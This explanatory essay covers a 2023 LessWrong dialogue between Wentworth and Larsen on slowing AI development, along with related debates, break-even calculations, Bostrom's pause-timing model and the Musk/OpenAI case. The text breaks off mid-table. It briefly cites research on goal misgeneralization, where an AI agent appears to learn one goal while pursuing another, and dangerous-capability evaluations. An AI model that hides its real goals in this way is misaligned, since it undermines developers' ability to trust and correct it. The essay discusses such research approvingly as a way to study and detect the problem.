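# Wentworth and Larsen on Buying Time: The 2023 Dialogue on How to Slow AI and Whom to Persuade

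## What the dialogue is and what led to it

On 9 January 2023 Akash Wasil, who was then writing about AI strategy, published an edited transcript on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long debated the dangers of advanced AI. In it two AI safety researchers, John Wentworth and Thomas Larsen, discuss how people worried about those dangers could slow the technology down. Wasil moderated the conversation and included only what he considered some of its key parts. He also posted the transcript on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

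The speakers call their subject "buying time," by which they mean any effort whose main intended benefit is to delay very powerful AI. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Both men think AGI could kill everyone. People in their field call a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, an existential risk, or x-risk. The speakers regard technical alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, as unfinished. Someone who doubts that researchers will finish before AGI arrives can try to speed up the research or delay AGI.

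### The post of November 2022

The conversation grew out of an earlier post, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, which Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published on 5 November 2022 (GreaterWrong, 2022). They presented it as a change of mind. A few months earlier, they had nearly always urged technically able people to work on the core problems of alignment, such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) or interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). Now they wanted more of those people to start by asking how to lengthen the time before AGI, make AI companies more concerned about x-risk, and give the companies clear things to do about it.

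They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were already working to buy time, and thought about 50% should be. Among community-builders, the people who recruit and organise newcomers to the field, they wanted the share to rise from about 10% to about 30%. The post's summary gives these targets as ranges, 40 to 60% and 20 to 40%, which are more appropriate because they offer no count of how many people were doing each kind of work. The request was still large. If 80% of researchers were working directly on alignment and only 50% should have been, three in eight of them would have had to switch.

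The authors wanted people to move from technical research to buying time if they had tried technical work and had reason to think others were better at it. They told people with promising approaches to the core of the problem to continue their research. They supported this advice with a rough calculation in which an hour spent buying time yielded more than an hour of research.

The advice rests on three assumptions. Larsen and colleagues expected AGI within 5 to 15 years of November 2022, or between late 2027 and late 2037. They thought alignment was hard, since AI systems would probably not be aligned by default and current approaches seemed unlikely to work. And they believed that earlier attempts to buy time had fallen far short of what was possible, which left room for more ambitious ones. A reader who rejects any of these assumptions has less reason to follow the advice. If AGI were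 fifty years off, one more year would add little, and if current methods were going to work, researchers would not need the extra year. Larsen and colleagues also admitted they had little experience with AI governance and even less with governments, so the post is much more about companies than about laws.

In their account, delay requires leaders and researchers at AI companies to take x-risk seriously and to have feasible measures to adopt. The authors expected companies that met both conditions to do less research on making AI more capable, publish fewer of their advances, coordinate more with one another, and hesitate longer before scaling up or deploying a system. The post gives three kinds of example.

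The authors put outreach first. They wanted more conferences that bring together staff from different AI companies and safety organisations, and cited a recent interpretability retreat that Anthropic had organised. Wasil and the third author, Olivia Jimenez, had run a one-day strategy retreat with a few company employees. The authors also wanted discussions that address the actual disagreements of researchers and decision-makers at the leading companies, and more contact with machine-learning researchers in general.

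Evaluations, or evals, are tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Beth Barnes was leading a project to build evals that would help people tell when a model might be dangerous. The hope was that a company would run one on an advanced model, see alarming behaviour and delay the model's release. In the best case, the result would be compelling enough to slow several companies down, which the authors thought might add years.

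The last kind is papers that ground theoretical worries in experiments or formal results. Lauro Langosco's work on "goal misgeneralization" showed how an AI agent that learns from rewards can appear to learn one goal while actually learning another. Alex Turner's work formalized the idea that agents have an incentive to seek power. Theorists had already proposed both ideas, but many people in machine learning found them vague, and the authors thought crisper versions would persuade companies and academics that alignment is difficult.

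Papers of this kind are technical research by any ordinary standard, so the "instead of" in the post's title overstates the contrast. Buying time is an aim that people can pursue by several methods, including research. The authors partly conceded this when they invited readers to suggest other labels and allowed that the main benefit of an evaluation might be that a company never releases a catastrophic system, with the delay as a by-product.

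The overlap is clearer still in *Ways to buy time*, a follow-up by the same authors published on 12 November 2022. *Ways to buy time* lists seven types of intervention. Besides outreach, joint events and more concrete written arguments, it proposes demonstrating alignment failures in existing models, attacking the alignment proposals that companies were likely to rely on, supporting safety and governance teams inside the companies, and developing shared safety standards. It classes three of the seven as technical, two as non-technical and two as a mixture. Under "other ideas", the authors also listed a prize contest for alignment research, reasoning that entrants from mainstream machine learning would discover how hard the problems are.

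The follow-up is also more cautious. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had commented on the first post that the world would probably get a lot worse if more people took its advice. In the follow-up, the authors said they agreed with many of his concerns, told readers to understand those concerns deeply before starting, and asked them to get in touch before doing anything risky.

### What Wentworth and Larsen discussed

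Given this history, it is easy to take the January dialogue for a debate about whether researchers should leave alignment work. It contains almost nothing on that question. Nowhere in the transcript do the two men weigh an hour of research against an hour of buying time, and Wentworth, a full-time researcher, never argues that others should stay in research. When he complains about opportunity cost, he is comparing one way of persuading AI companies with another. The disagreement is about how anyone could buy time at all. Wasil arranged the material under seven headings, in this order:

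1. Outreach to decision-makers or to employees in general. Wentworth wants to know which specific people should take which specific actions. Larsen agrees that this is the better use of effort but still sees value in reaching ordinary staff.
2. The epsilon fallacy, Wentworth's name for defending a tiny improvement while ignoring the larger one that the same effort could have bought.
3. How to identify the decisions that matter. Larsen names four: how to design and scale up models, how far to coordinate with rival companies at the critical moment, when to use a system inside the company, and when to release it outside.
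4. Concrete stories. Wasil asks Larsen to imagine a case in which it helped that an average employee cared about x-risk. Larsen supplies one, and adds that companies need what he calls operational adequacy, the ability to notice dangers and act on them in daily work.
5. Wentworth's view of institutions. He explains why organisations tend to decide worse as they grow, starting from legibility: how easily others in an organisation can see and credit the value of a piece of work.
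6. AI companies as institutions. The two ask whether a company such as OpenAI could escape these problems, and use evaluations as their test case.
7. "The Elon Musk Problem", Wentworth's warning that people who become convinced of the danger may respond in ways that make it worse. Larsen accepts the warning and turns to race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster because its rivals might get there first.

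In a comment under the transcript, Wasil called the discussion unusually productive and said that both men had at moments changed their minds or refined their thinking. The transcript contains such moments, though the changes are modest. Larsen says he is probably making mistakes of the kind Wentworth calls the epsilon fallacy. Wentworth grants that if OpenAI has only about a hundred employees, that is a good argument for talking to all of them.

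A more consequential change comes about halfway through, when Wentworth revises his understanding of Larsen's aim. He had thought Larsen wanted to spread concern about x-risk, but now takes him to want to turn a whole company into an organisation that thinks sanely about the danger and acts on it. Larsen endorses this description and adds that he doesn't think the November post said this. So in January he was defending an aim that he and his co-authors had not clearly stated in November, and criticisms of the post do not necessarily apply to that aim.

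Larsen and Wasil had co-written the post under discussion, and Jimenez reviewed the transcript before publication, so Wentworth was the only one of the four without a stake in the post. It is hard to see how this affected the selection, since Wentworth does most of the talking and makes most of the sharper remarks.

### The two speakers

Wentworth works on the theory behind alignment. Episode 15 of the interview podcast AXRP (May 2022) summarized his research plan as "understanding agency via natural abstractions". A natural abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that very different minds would all arrive at, because it contains the information useful for prediction. His standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly destroy any usable knowledge of their individual movements, so after a short while only the energy, the number of particles and the volume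 can help anyone, human or alien, predict what the gas will do. If AI systems also form concepts of this kind, researchers might learn to find them inside a neural network and direct the system towards a good one.

In December 2022, a month before the dialogue appeared, Wentworth published a progress update on this plan. A year earlier, he had given it better than even odds of working before AGI killed everyone. He had privately guessed that it would take eight years, with about three to settle the core concepts and five to put the theory into practice. He now thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead, since theory had gone faster than he expected, though practice had gone somewhat slower. An attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world on a grid, "basically did not work", but a related calculation on an image-generating network went quite well.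 He gave 40% odds that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one to two years.

In the update and the discussion beneath it, Wentworth gave a median estimate for AGI of 10 to 15 years, inside the range that Larsen and colleagues assumed, and he shared their view that the default outcome was catastrophe. He and Larsen therefore don't argue in the dialogue about whether time is short. Wentworth also held that a plan should depend only on actions the planner can take alone, plus whatever other people will predictably do anyway. He ridiculed plans in which a major AI company becomes the least dysfunctional organisation of several hundred people on the planet. He applies this rule in the dialogue when he doubts Larsen's hopes for OpenAI.

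According to MATS's profile *Thomas Larsen*, Larsen studied under Wentworth in the summer 2022 round of MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with established researchers. That round had 31 scholars and 7 mentors, and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. Larsen wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety there, and later joined the winter 2023 round under Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. He credits the programme with more than tripling the speed at which he learned. Without it, he says, he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decision under uncertainty, on his own and because he liked the mathematics.

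Mentor and student drew different conclusions about such training. Wentworth wrote in December that his version of the programme saved participants at least three years by getting them past the bad ideas that everyone has first. Larsen and his co-authors had written in November that the median scholar could produce useful papers or run good outreach, but would probably not make a major conceptual advance.

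Wentworth has continued to work on theory. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he reports that he spent most of 2023 and 2024 on "natural latents", a mathematical treatment of natural abstraction, and is now looking for a way to make further progress. *Natural Latents* (2025), which came out of that work, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that one agent's internal concepts will translate into another's.

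Larsen left research for policy. He worked at MIRI and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. Its biography *Thomas Larsen* also mentions contract work for OpenAI and work on standards for frontier AI. According to a later MATS biography, he then moved to the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, and co-wrote its widely read forecast *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project now lists him as a research lead and as lead author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario setting out the group's recommendation to US policymakers.

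## How to decide between alignment research and slowing AI

Larsen and colleagues argued in November that a researcher who spends a year on alignment adds one researcher-year of work, while a person who delays AGI by a year gives everyone in the field another year. Hiring more researchers cannot fully replace that extra time, because some research steps depend on earlier ones.

They also thought that most people would give up little by switching to buying time. They saw alignment research as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce most of the value. By their estimate the best researchers may be worth 50 to 100 times the median, so the field loses little when a median researcher leaves. They thought buying time was less heavy-tailed and suited many people better, because it requires strengthening existing ideas, designing experiments and talking to machine-learning researchers rather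 than generating and formalising new ideas, as work on the core of alignment does.

Commenters disputed both claims. Emrik pointed out that buying time depends on social influence, which is also concentrated in a few hands because well-known people attract more attention. Another commenter replied that the authors had described a good empirical researcher, and that alignment work needs such people just as much. People also have trouble judging where they stand. The authors thought it fairly easy to tell who is in the top 10 to 20% of junior researchers, but extremely hard to tell which of the top 10% will prove exceptional, so people well below the top can follow their advice more easily.

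The multiplier also depends on the assumption that researchers mainly lack time. A commenter posting as TW123 thought coordination between companies might matter more because it would lead them to adopt safety methods, and extra years of research do little good if nobody uses the results.

### How much delay a career has to buy

Wasil, posting as Akash (2022), also put *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on the EA Forum, where commenters tried to do the arithmetic. Emrik's version is the simplest. Suppose AGI is n years away and p people work on alignment. An average researcher who stays in research contributes n researcher-years. One who switches and delays AGI by m years contributes m × p. The average researcher should therefore buy time if

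m × p > n

With n = 10 and p = 300, m has to exceed one thirtieth of a year, or about 12 days. That is a low threshold for a ten-year career, about 1.2 days of delay for each year worked.

Emrik noted that the formula treats the two kinds of work as independent, although each probably helps the other. Emrik added that a plain count of years leaves out the way a good idea found early can make everyone else's later research more efficient.

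If a few researchers contribute far more than the rest, the delay a person must buy to justify switching from alignment research to slowing AI depends heavily on who they are. For illustration, if a tenth of researchers are worth 50 times the median and the rest are at the median, the average researcher is worth 5.9 times the median. A median researcher would then need to buy only about 2 days of delay over ten years, while a top researcher would need to buy about 103. This arithmetic supports advising most researchers to consider switching and the best to stay.

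Larsen and colleagues estimated, in a rough calculation they had not published, that one hour a researcher spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted research hours. They called their assumptions conservative, partly because they had left out their belief that research is more heavy-tailed than buying time. With 300 researchers, 12 seconds of delay yields one research hour. If all hours were of equal quality, their estimate would mean that an hour's effort delays AGI by 18 to 60 seconds.

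Linch, another commenter on the EA Forum, doubted that anyone could achieve so much. Linch guessed that about 300 people worked on alignment and about 30,000 on making AI more capable, and concluded that buying time was naively 100 times less efficient than alignment research. To see why, suppose progress is proportional to the number of people working on AI, and someone spends ten years cancelling out the work of one average AI developer. That removes 1/30,000 of ten years' progress and delays AGI by about three hours. To delay AGI by 12 days, the person would have to be 100 times better than average at slowing AI.

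Emrik's and Linch's calculations can both be correct, because Emrik's gives the delay someone needs to achieve and Linch's the delay they might achieve. Together they show how optimistic the authors' estimate was. On Linch's assumptions, an hour of effort delays AGI by about an eighth of a second, so a person would have to be 150 to 500 times more effective to delay it by 18 to 60 seconds per hour.

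Emrik replied that the number of people advancing AI cancels out of the comparison because it makes both research and buying time less likely to succeed. This is true of the delay needed, since the 30,000 appear nowhere in the formula, but the number does affect how much delay is achievable if people try to slow AI by persuading developers one at a time. Linch answered that companies would gladly adopt a cheap alignment method, and might even thank its inventors, but that asking people to hold off on building AGI gets harder as more of them have a stake in it. Emrik accepted these as fair points and added that good arguments can also reach more people in a larger field.

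Linch's estimate is weak because it assumes that progress depends on headcount. This may even overstate the delay from persuading one engineer to quit, since the company can hire a replacement. But the assumption is little help in estimating the effect of a law, or of an agreement that makes every leading company wait. A team of five working for a year needs to delay AGI by about six days to break even. An evaluation that held up all the leading developers for a month would easily exceed that, while one that held up a single company might not delay AGI at all if its rivals carried on. Even though the break-even figure is low, someone considering a switch therefore needs a plausible way to affect many developers at once.

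### The same sums with newer numbers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, up from 300 in 2022. Non-technical work, such as governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500, though some of that growth may come from counting more organisations. The figures are intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. One commenter noticed that the author kept revising past totals upwards, and suggested that the current count might be 50 to 100% too low.

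Nobody has a comparable count of the people advancing AI, but another commenter on the same analysis inferred that their number was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If Linch's 30,000 was right for 2022, there would be roughly 66,000 to 82,000 by 2025 at that rate. The middle of Larsen and colleagues' original range for the time left falls in late 2032, six years from now.

| | 2022 figures | Newer figures |
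|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers | 300 | 600 |
| People advancing AI | 30,000 | 66,000–82,000 |
| Years until AGI | 10 | 6 |
| Delay needed to break even | 12 days | 3.7 days |
| Delay from cancelling one average developer | 3 hours | 38–48 minutes |
| How far above average one must be | 100 times | 110–137 times |

The delay needed has fallen by more than two-thirds, but so has the delay an average person can achieve, so the last row has hardly changed. The date of AGI doesn't affect that row, because more years raise both delays in the same proportion. The delay needed would be about 29 hours if AGI were only two years away, and 12 days again if it were nineteen years away. It helps that the comparison doesn't depend on the date, because forecasts are unreliable. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people consistently make big mistakes when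 thinking about AGI timelines.

Growth in the field favours later delays. The analysis found that the technical workforce had grown by 21% a year. Six more years at that rate would bring it to about 1,900 people, and a delay just before AGI would help all of them. An average researcher would then need to delay AGI by little more than a day.

AI systems that do research would have a larger effect. Suppose they let 600 researchers produce what 6,000 could have produced unaided. A delay at that point would yield ten times as much research, and the bar would fall by a factor of ten. But the same systems would speed up the people building more capable AI. Progress would depend less on headcount and more on how much computing power each company gave these systems. Persuading one engineer to leave would then achieve almost nothing. A company that moved a tenth of that computing power from capabilities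 to alignment would slow one and speed up the other without anyone changing careers.

### Whether the effort would delay AI at all

So far m has been positive, but people who try to slow AI may speed it up instead, and a modest chance of that can undo the case for switching. Someone with a 60% chance of delaying AGI by 30 days and a 40% chance of bringing it forward by 30 days would produce an expected delay of 6 days, half of what Emrik's original example requires.

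Oliver Habryka warned about the post partly because, he argued, telling people how powerful AGI will be mostly makes them want to help build it so that they have a say in what happens. Talented people had already joined AI companies to gain influence, and he thought the main effect had been faster progress. He also expected vague concern about safety to turn into a fight over who controls AI, which would make decisions worse.

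Habryka also worried about how advocacy affects advocates. He thought people seeking political power are tempted to exaggerate or lie, and that honest colleagues then gradually leave. When a reader asked why they couldn't give up a little integrity while the world was at stake and recover it afterwards, he answered that people who have become slightly less clear-headed tend to care less about staying clear-headed, so one compromise leads to the next. He considered this especially dangerous for young people new to the field. Buying time was still among the top candidates for his own work, but the idea of 10,000 people attempting it together frightened him.

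In the comments on *Ways to buy time*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, offered some evidence on the quality of outreach. He had asked at least 19 people to make a case to him for working on alignment, and only two gave one that he didn't find clearly flawed. One argued that AI risk is non-trivially likely, and the other that the worry is speculative but worth investigating. A common failure was having no good answer when asked why, if InstructGPT (an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions) basically does what users want, a larger version wouldn't do the same. Shah estimated that about 50 people in the world could make a case that met his standard. He feared that wide outreach would slow AI, if at all, by spreading false beliefs about why it is dangerous.

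The sample was small and Shah was the only judge, so the result doesn't show how common good arguments are. Another commenter, JanB, suggested that people just hadn't practised, and guessed that he could pass after one to three months of preparation. Shah didn't expect most people to make that effort. The test is still a useful warning to anyone planning to speak to AI researchers, because Shah already took the risk seriously and most researchers would be harder to convince.

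Jan Kulveit, who commented on both LessWrong and Akash's EA Forum copy, argued that anyone whom a single post could persuade to leave research is probably a poor fit for ambitious work on buying time. He thought the authors had reinvented AI governance and strategy under another name, apparently without talking to the people already doing it. He also warned that an influx of newcomers who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one could easily do harm.

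Kulveit's argument is stronger against urging many people to switch than against any one person's decision to do so. Someone may have had good reasons to move before reading the post, and a newcomer can learn. Mau, a commenter, suggested at least ten hours of reading and ten of conversation about governance before trying to contribute, and Habryka agreed that the reading was worth doing.

The post had already addressed some of this. It argued that most machine-learning researchers had never seriously engaged with several well-supported claims, such as that AI systems can exploit badly specified rewards. It favored outreach that would also reveal where alignment researchers were wrong. It also considered it unlikely that too many people would switch, because the field put so much emphasis on technical work.

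*Ways to buy time* added the condition that people should be able to notice if their work was speeding up AGI or clouding their judgement. It also said the most important projects didn't necessarily need the most people. One or two highly competent teams could organise all the events that bring companies together, while more people could work on demonstrating alignment failures in existing models, finding flaws in alignment proposals or writing more concrete arguments.

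This answers part of Habryka's worry, since the projects meant for large numbers of people are mostly technical. Shah still thought that large-scale demonstrations would probably do harm, because the most viral example would dominate the debate even if it wasn't the most accurate. However, RobertM pointed out in a reply on the EA Forum that many advances in capabilities had come from work that began as alignment research, so research can backfire too. A person who asks whole companies to change course can still do more damage than one whose research goes nowhere.

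### When a delay is worth most

Larsen and colleagues valued end time, the period shortly before AGI, above earlier time because researchers will know the most then and have the most capable AI tools. One commenter asked what the distinction meant, since any delay adds time before AGI. The difference is in which AI systems researchers have during the added time. A one-year pause in 2023 would have given them another year with 2023 models, while a one-year pause just before AGI would give them another year with systems much closer to the one they have to make safe.

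Mau thought that talking about "buying time" in general blurred this distinction. If cautious companies slow down early, they may use up a lead that would have let them pause later, and so lose end time in exchange for time that is less valuable. Mau would rather people worked on standards, regulation and coordination for the final stage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models the same choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is any pause between that point and deployment. He assumes that safety improves fastest at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk of catastrophe falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2, then by 25% a year for one year, and more slowly after that. A 3.6-month pause at the start of Phase 2 therefore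 removes about 30% of the remaining risk. The same 3.6 months in Phase 1, with risk falling by 10% a year, would remove about 3%.

He weighs this against the deaths that would occur during the delay. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without AGI and would have about 1,400 if AGI went well, and he discounts later benefits. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 10% a year until then. The best pause before deployment is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 3 years if it is 80%.

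Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When the decision-maker can also speed up Phase 1, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends doing so in many cases. In the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best launch date is about 11 months before AGI would otherwise have been available. At 80%, there is no reason to speed up Phase 1, and the three-year pause is still best. But if AGI is ten years away, the best launch date is two years early even at 80%.

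Someone worried about extinction can accept Bostrom's point about late pauses without accepting the case for speed. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work, although he cites his earlier argument that even very long delays could be best once future people count. Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom also assumes the rates of safety progress, and a late pause would lose much of its advantage if researchers learned less from the finished system than he supposes.

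Bostrom also urges caution about early pauses, because people who conclude that one was pointless may refuse another when it would help. People can still prepare rules for slowing AI years before AGI is near. Mau suggested standards for which training runs companies should avoid and when they should stop one, and changes to antitrust law, which might otherwise prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. Such rules will buy end time only if companies still follow them when AGI is close.

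## How to choose whom to persuade, and of what

Any rule for slowing AI needs someone with the authority to adopt it, and most people in a company or government lack that authority. Wentworth opened the dialogue by asking which specific people should take which specific actions. He thinks anyone planning to change minds should answer this question first.

Wentworth's example was a start-up that sells software to hospitals. Few of the people who saw its Google ads or banners in medical trade magazines would have any say over what a hospital buys. He would instead list the hospitals and use the staff pages of their websites to work out who probably makes the decision at each. Then he would call those people, track them down at conferences, or put a folding chair on the pavement outside their homes.

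For a law on AI, he would likewise look for the congressional staff who would write it, the swing votes or judges who would decide whether it took effect, and the officials who would enforce it, rather than try to start a giant political movement. The officials might be enough on their own if they already had the necessary powers. At an AI company, he would find out who decides whether to publish an advance, since the nominal leaders often don't control such decisions. He would also take those people through the reasoning until they saw why the decision was right, because a vague admission that AI is dangerous would not be enough.

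Larsen asked how outreach to ordinary employees could do harm. Wentworth called this the wrong question. He thought making random employees more concerned about x-risk might well do some good, though he wasn't sure, but he claimed it could not plausibly do much good for the effort it took. He estimated that 80% of the value lay in identifying the right people and decisions and then contacting those people. Larsen fully agreed, so they differed only on whether the less efficient kind of outreach was still worth doing.

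A commenter answered Larsen's question by saying that if someone with no good ideas about alignment lectures an engineer, the lecture may confirm the engineer's suspicion that people worried about AI don't know what they are talking about. Shah tested 19 people and most of them argued badly, which suggests that this would happen often.

### The epsilon fallacy

Larsen argued that good decisions at AI companies matter so much that even an indirect, lossy way of improving them is worth a lot. Wentworth replied by citing the epsilon fallacy, which he had described in an earlier essay and named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

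In the essay, novice programmers try to speed up a program that takes 100 seconds to run. They make its first step ten times faster, and the total falls to 99.7 seconds. They can defend their work in three ways:

- The change was an improvement, so it was good.
- Another hundred changes like it would add up to a major improvement.
- The program is very expensive to run, so even a tiny saving is worth a lot of money.

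None of the three defences accounts for what the programmers could have done with the same time. Suppose one step takes 95 of the 100 seconds. Doubling the speed of that step would save 47.5 seconds, while making everything else instantaneous would save only 5. The second defence would also be false, because the programmers would run out of things to speed up after about sixteen such savings. Wentworth advises timing every part of the program before improving any of it.

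Larsen's argument resembles the third defence, and he admitted that he was probably making mistakes of this kind. But pursuing a small gain is a mistake only if the person could have found a larger one for the same effort. Wentworth claimed in his essay that a larger gain is usually available, because most of the world is more like a slow program than a sum of many small causes.

Wentworth's main evidence was the fall in US carbon emissions. American power companies had been switching from coal to natural gas, which emits about half as much carbon for the same energy. He wrote that this switch explained practically all of the fall over the previous ten years, and that everything else, including decades of academic research on solar panels, contributed almost nothing.

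A commenter checked this against figures from the US Energy Information Administration. Carbon emissions from US energy generation fell by 28% between 2005 and 2017, and shifts between fossil fuels explained only about half of the fall. Wentworth answered that gas was still the largest factor, but he accepted that solar and wind had cut emissions substantially and that a couple of his statements were wrong. He fell back on the 80/20 rule, a rough generalisation that a fifth of the causes produce four-fifths of an effect. Someone objected that this rule is easy to support with cherry-picked examples, and treated it as a hypothesis to check in each case.

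Two further objections matter more for people trying to slow AI. The first is that replacing all coal with gas can at best halve emissions, so anyone who wants a deeper cut needs other technologies, even if they achieve little at first. The second, from a commenter, is that many solar researchers had done their work before there was good reason to expect much from fracking, the drilling method behind the gas boom. The commenter asked what principle could have led them to work on something else. Wentworth said he totally agreed, though he thought solar thermal power and thorium had looked at least as promising as solar panels. People choosing a cause often learn where the bottleneck was only afterwards, because they can't measure it in advance the way programmers can time an existing program.

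Small gains can add up, and Wentworth gives the example of human height, which depends on many genes with a small effect each. He suggests looking for a bell-shaped distribution, which often results from adding up many small causes. Another commenter points out that small gains are also what remain after people have made the large, easy improvements. Wentworth concedes in a footnote that people who are bad at predicting which approach will succeed have reason to try several.

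The effect of outreach to an AI company could depend on reaching one person, or it could add up across many. If one executive decides whether to release a model, convincing ninety-nine other people may change nothing. But any employee might be able to notice a dangerous result and raise the alarm, as in the story Larsen made up during the dialogue. If 100 employees each have an independent 2% chance of catching the problem, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. The true figure would be lower because real employees are not independent, since a company that punishes bad news silences all of them at once.

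### Decisions nobody can specify yet

Larsen had two other reasons for talking to ordinary staff. He guessed that OpenAI had only about a hundred employees and that a typical engineer was only a few steps from the leadership, so good ideas would spread. Wentworth granted the point about size, but that argument gets weaker as a company grows, and Larsen contrasted OpenAI with Google, which had more than 100,000 employees.

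His other reason was that outsiders could not yet know what to ask for. He could list four kinds of decision that would matter (model design and scaling, coordination with rivals, internal use, and public release), but he couldn't say which choice would be right in any of them. He expected the decisive events to happen mostly inside the companies, in circumstances he had probably not imagined. The only specific change he wanted was for OpenAI to stop publishing its advances. Beyond that, he hoped to improve how the whole company thought about AGI, so that it would make better decisions when they arose.

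Wentworth was torn, because better decision-making would clearly be valuable but he thought it extremely hard to achieve in any organisation of more than about ten people, even for the person running it. He also described an exchange that he admitted was uncharitable. Person A wants to help people think better about x-risk so that they make better decisions. Person B asks which people and which decisions. Person A has no idea, and hopes that the people they help will think of something. Wentworth didn't accuse Larsen of reasoning like this, but said the resemblance worried him. If Person A can't identify the people who matter, there is little reason to think that A is talking to them.

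Larsen's list partly answers this. Someone can find out who approves releases at a company without knowing which future release that person should block. They can focus on the few people who will make the four kinds of decision, and prepare them to judge circumstances that no outsider can foresee. This would keep most of the efficiency of Wentworth's approach while allowing for Larsen's uncertainty.

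A commenter on the transcript thought both men put too much weight on decisions, and that a person's deep orientation, meaning what they are fundamentally trying to do, matters more. The commenter would rather have one project manager who really understood how hard technical alignment is than five who agreed to delay publishing ten particular things for six months, because a manager who still wants above all to invent AGI will keep making decisions that serve that aim. The commenter also noted that senior people are harder to reach and more guarded, because so many others are trying to influence them, and that talking to ordinary researchers is good practice.

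The five-to-one exchange rate is a guess, and a changed outlook is much harder to verify than a delayed paper. It is also hard to predict how a new outlook will change what people do.

### The Elon Musk problem

Wentworth's example of this was Elon Musk, one of the first famous people to accept that AI might be an existential risk. According to Wentworth, Musk promptly decided that the real problem was too little access to AGI, and funded OpenAI to build advanced AI and give it away. Wentworth said it was not uncommon to think that the harm from this plausibly outweighed the good from all other efforts to spread the word about AI risk.

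The founders' emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, support the warning better than they support the details. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed the laboratory in May 2015. He told Musk he thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", and a month later he agreed to Altman's outline of the project.

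When the others planned to announce $100 million in funding, Musk told them to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to OpenAI (2024), he ended up giving less than $45 million, while other donors gave more than $90 million.

The founders were also less committed to open-sourcing than Wentworth suggests. Altman's outline left them to decide case by case what to share. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything would help it recruit for the time being, and Musk agreed.

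Fear of Google was at least as important. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. Ten years later he testified that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that nobody had promised Musk that everything would be open-sourced, and that Musk really cared about beating Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The lawyer was arguing for a client, but Musk also gave Google as the reason for starting a rival.

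In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding mission, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk had meanwhile started his own AI company, xAI, and he acknowledged in court that it was run for profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

A commenter on the transcript objected that Wentworth had cherry-picked the case of Musk, and asked whether Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has funded a great deal of AI safety work, was a counterexample. The commenter added that Musk had formed his views by 2014, when the evidence about AI was very different. These are fair objections. A single case shows that persuasion can backfire badly, but not how often it does.

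The case counts against alarming powerful people without giving them anything useful to do, because they can turn a bad idea into a large organisation. It counts less clearly against Wentworth's rule, which also requires a specific action and the reasons for it. The letter of January 2016 came closer to meeting that standard, because it made a specific argument about a specific policy to a man who could change it. The founders discussed the letter the same morning. But Sutskever may already have held the view he expressed, and the founders had already launched OpenAI. Anyone hoping to influence someone like Musk would have to make a request before that person settled on a project.

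### A race between governments

Wentworth also mentioned the fear that raising the alarm would lead the US government to race China to AGI. Winning that race has since become American policy. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." Just Security called it the administration's most comprehensive statement of how it meant to beat China.

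It is much less clear that people worried about x-risk caused this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the technology industry used the idea of a race to promote its own agenda, from military partnerships to lighter regulation. Some who promoted the idea were sincerely concerned, while others wanted government contracts or returns on their investments. They would have had these motives even if nobody had warned about extinction. Still, the warnings may have helped them, because a government that is told AGI will be overwhelmingly powerful has a reason to want it first.

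Larsen agreed in the dialogue that convincing people of the danger could do harm as well as good, and said he was more excited about trying to influence the AI companies. He thought it would be good if the leading projects merged into one. By 2026 he had changed his approach.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 Larsen and five co-authors published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the US and China agree to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, sets out most of the necessary decisions in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

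| Who has to decide | Decision |
|---|---|
| The US president | Propose joint regulation of AI to China |
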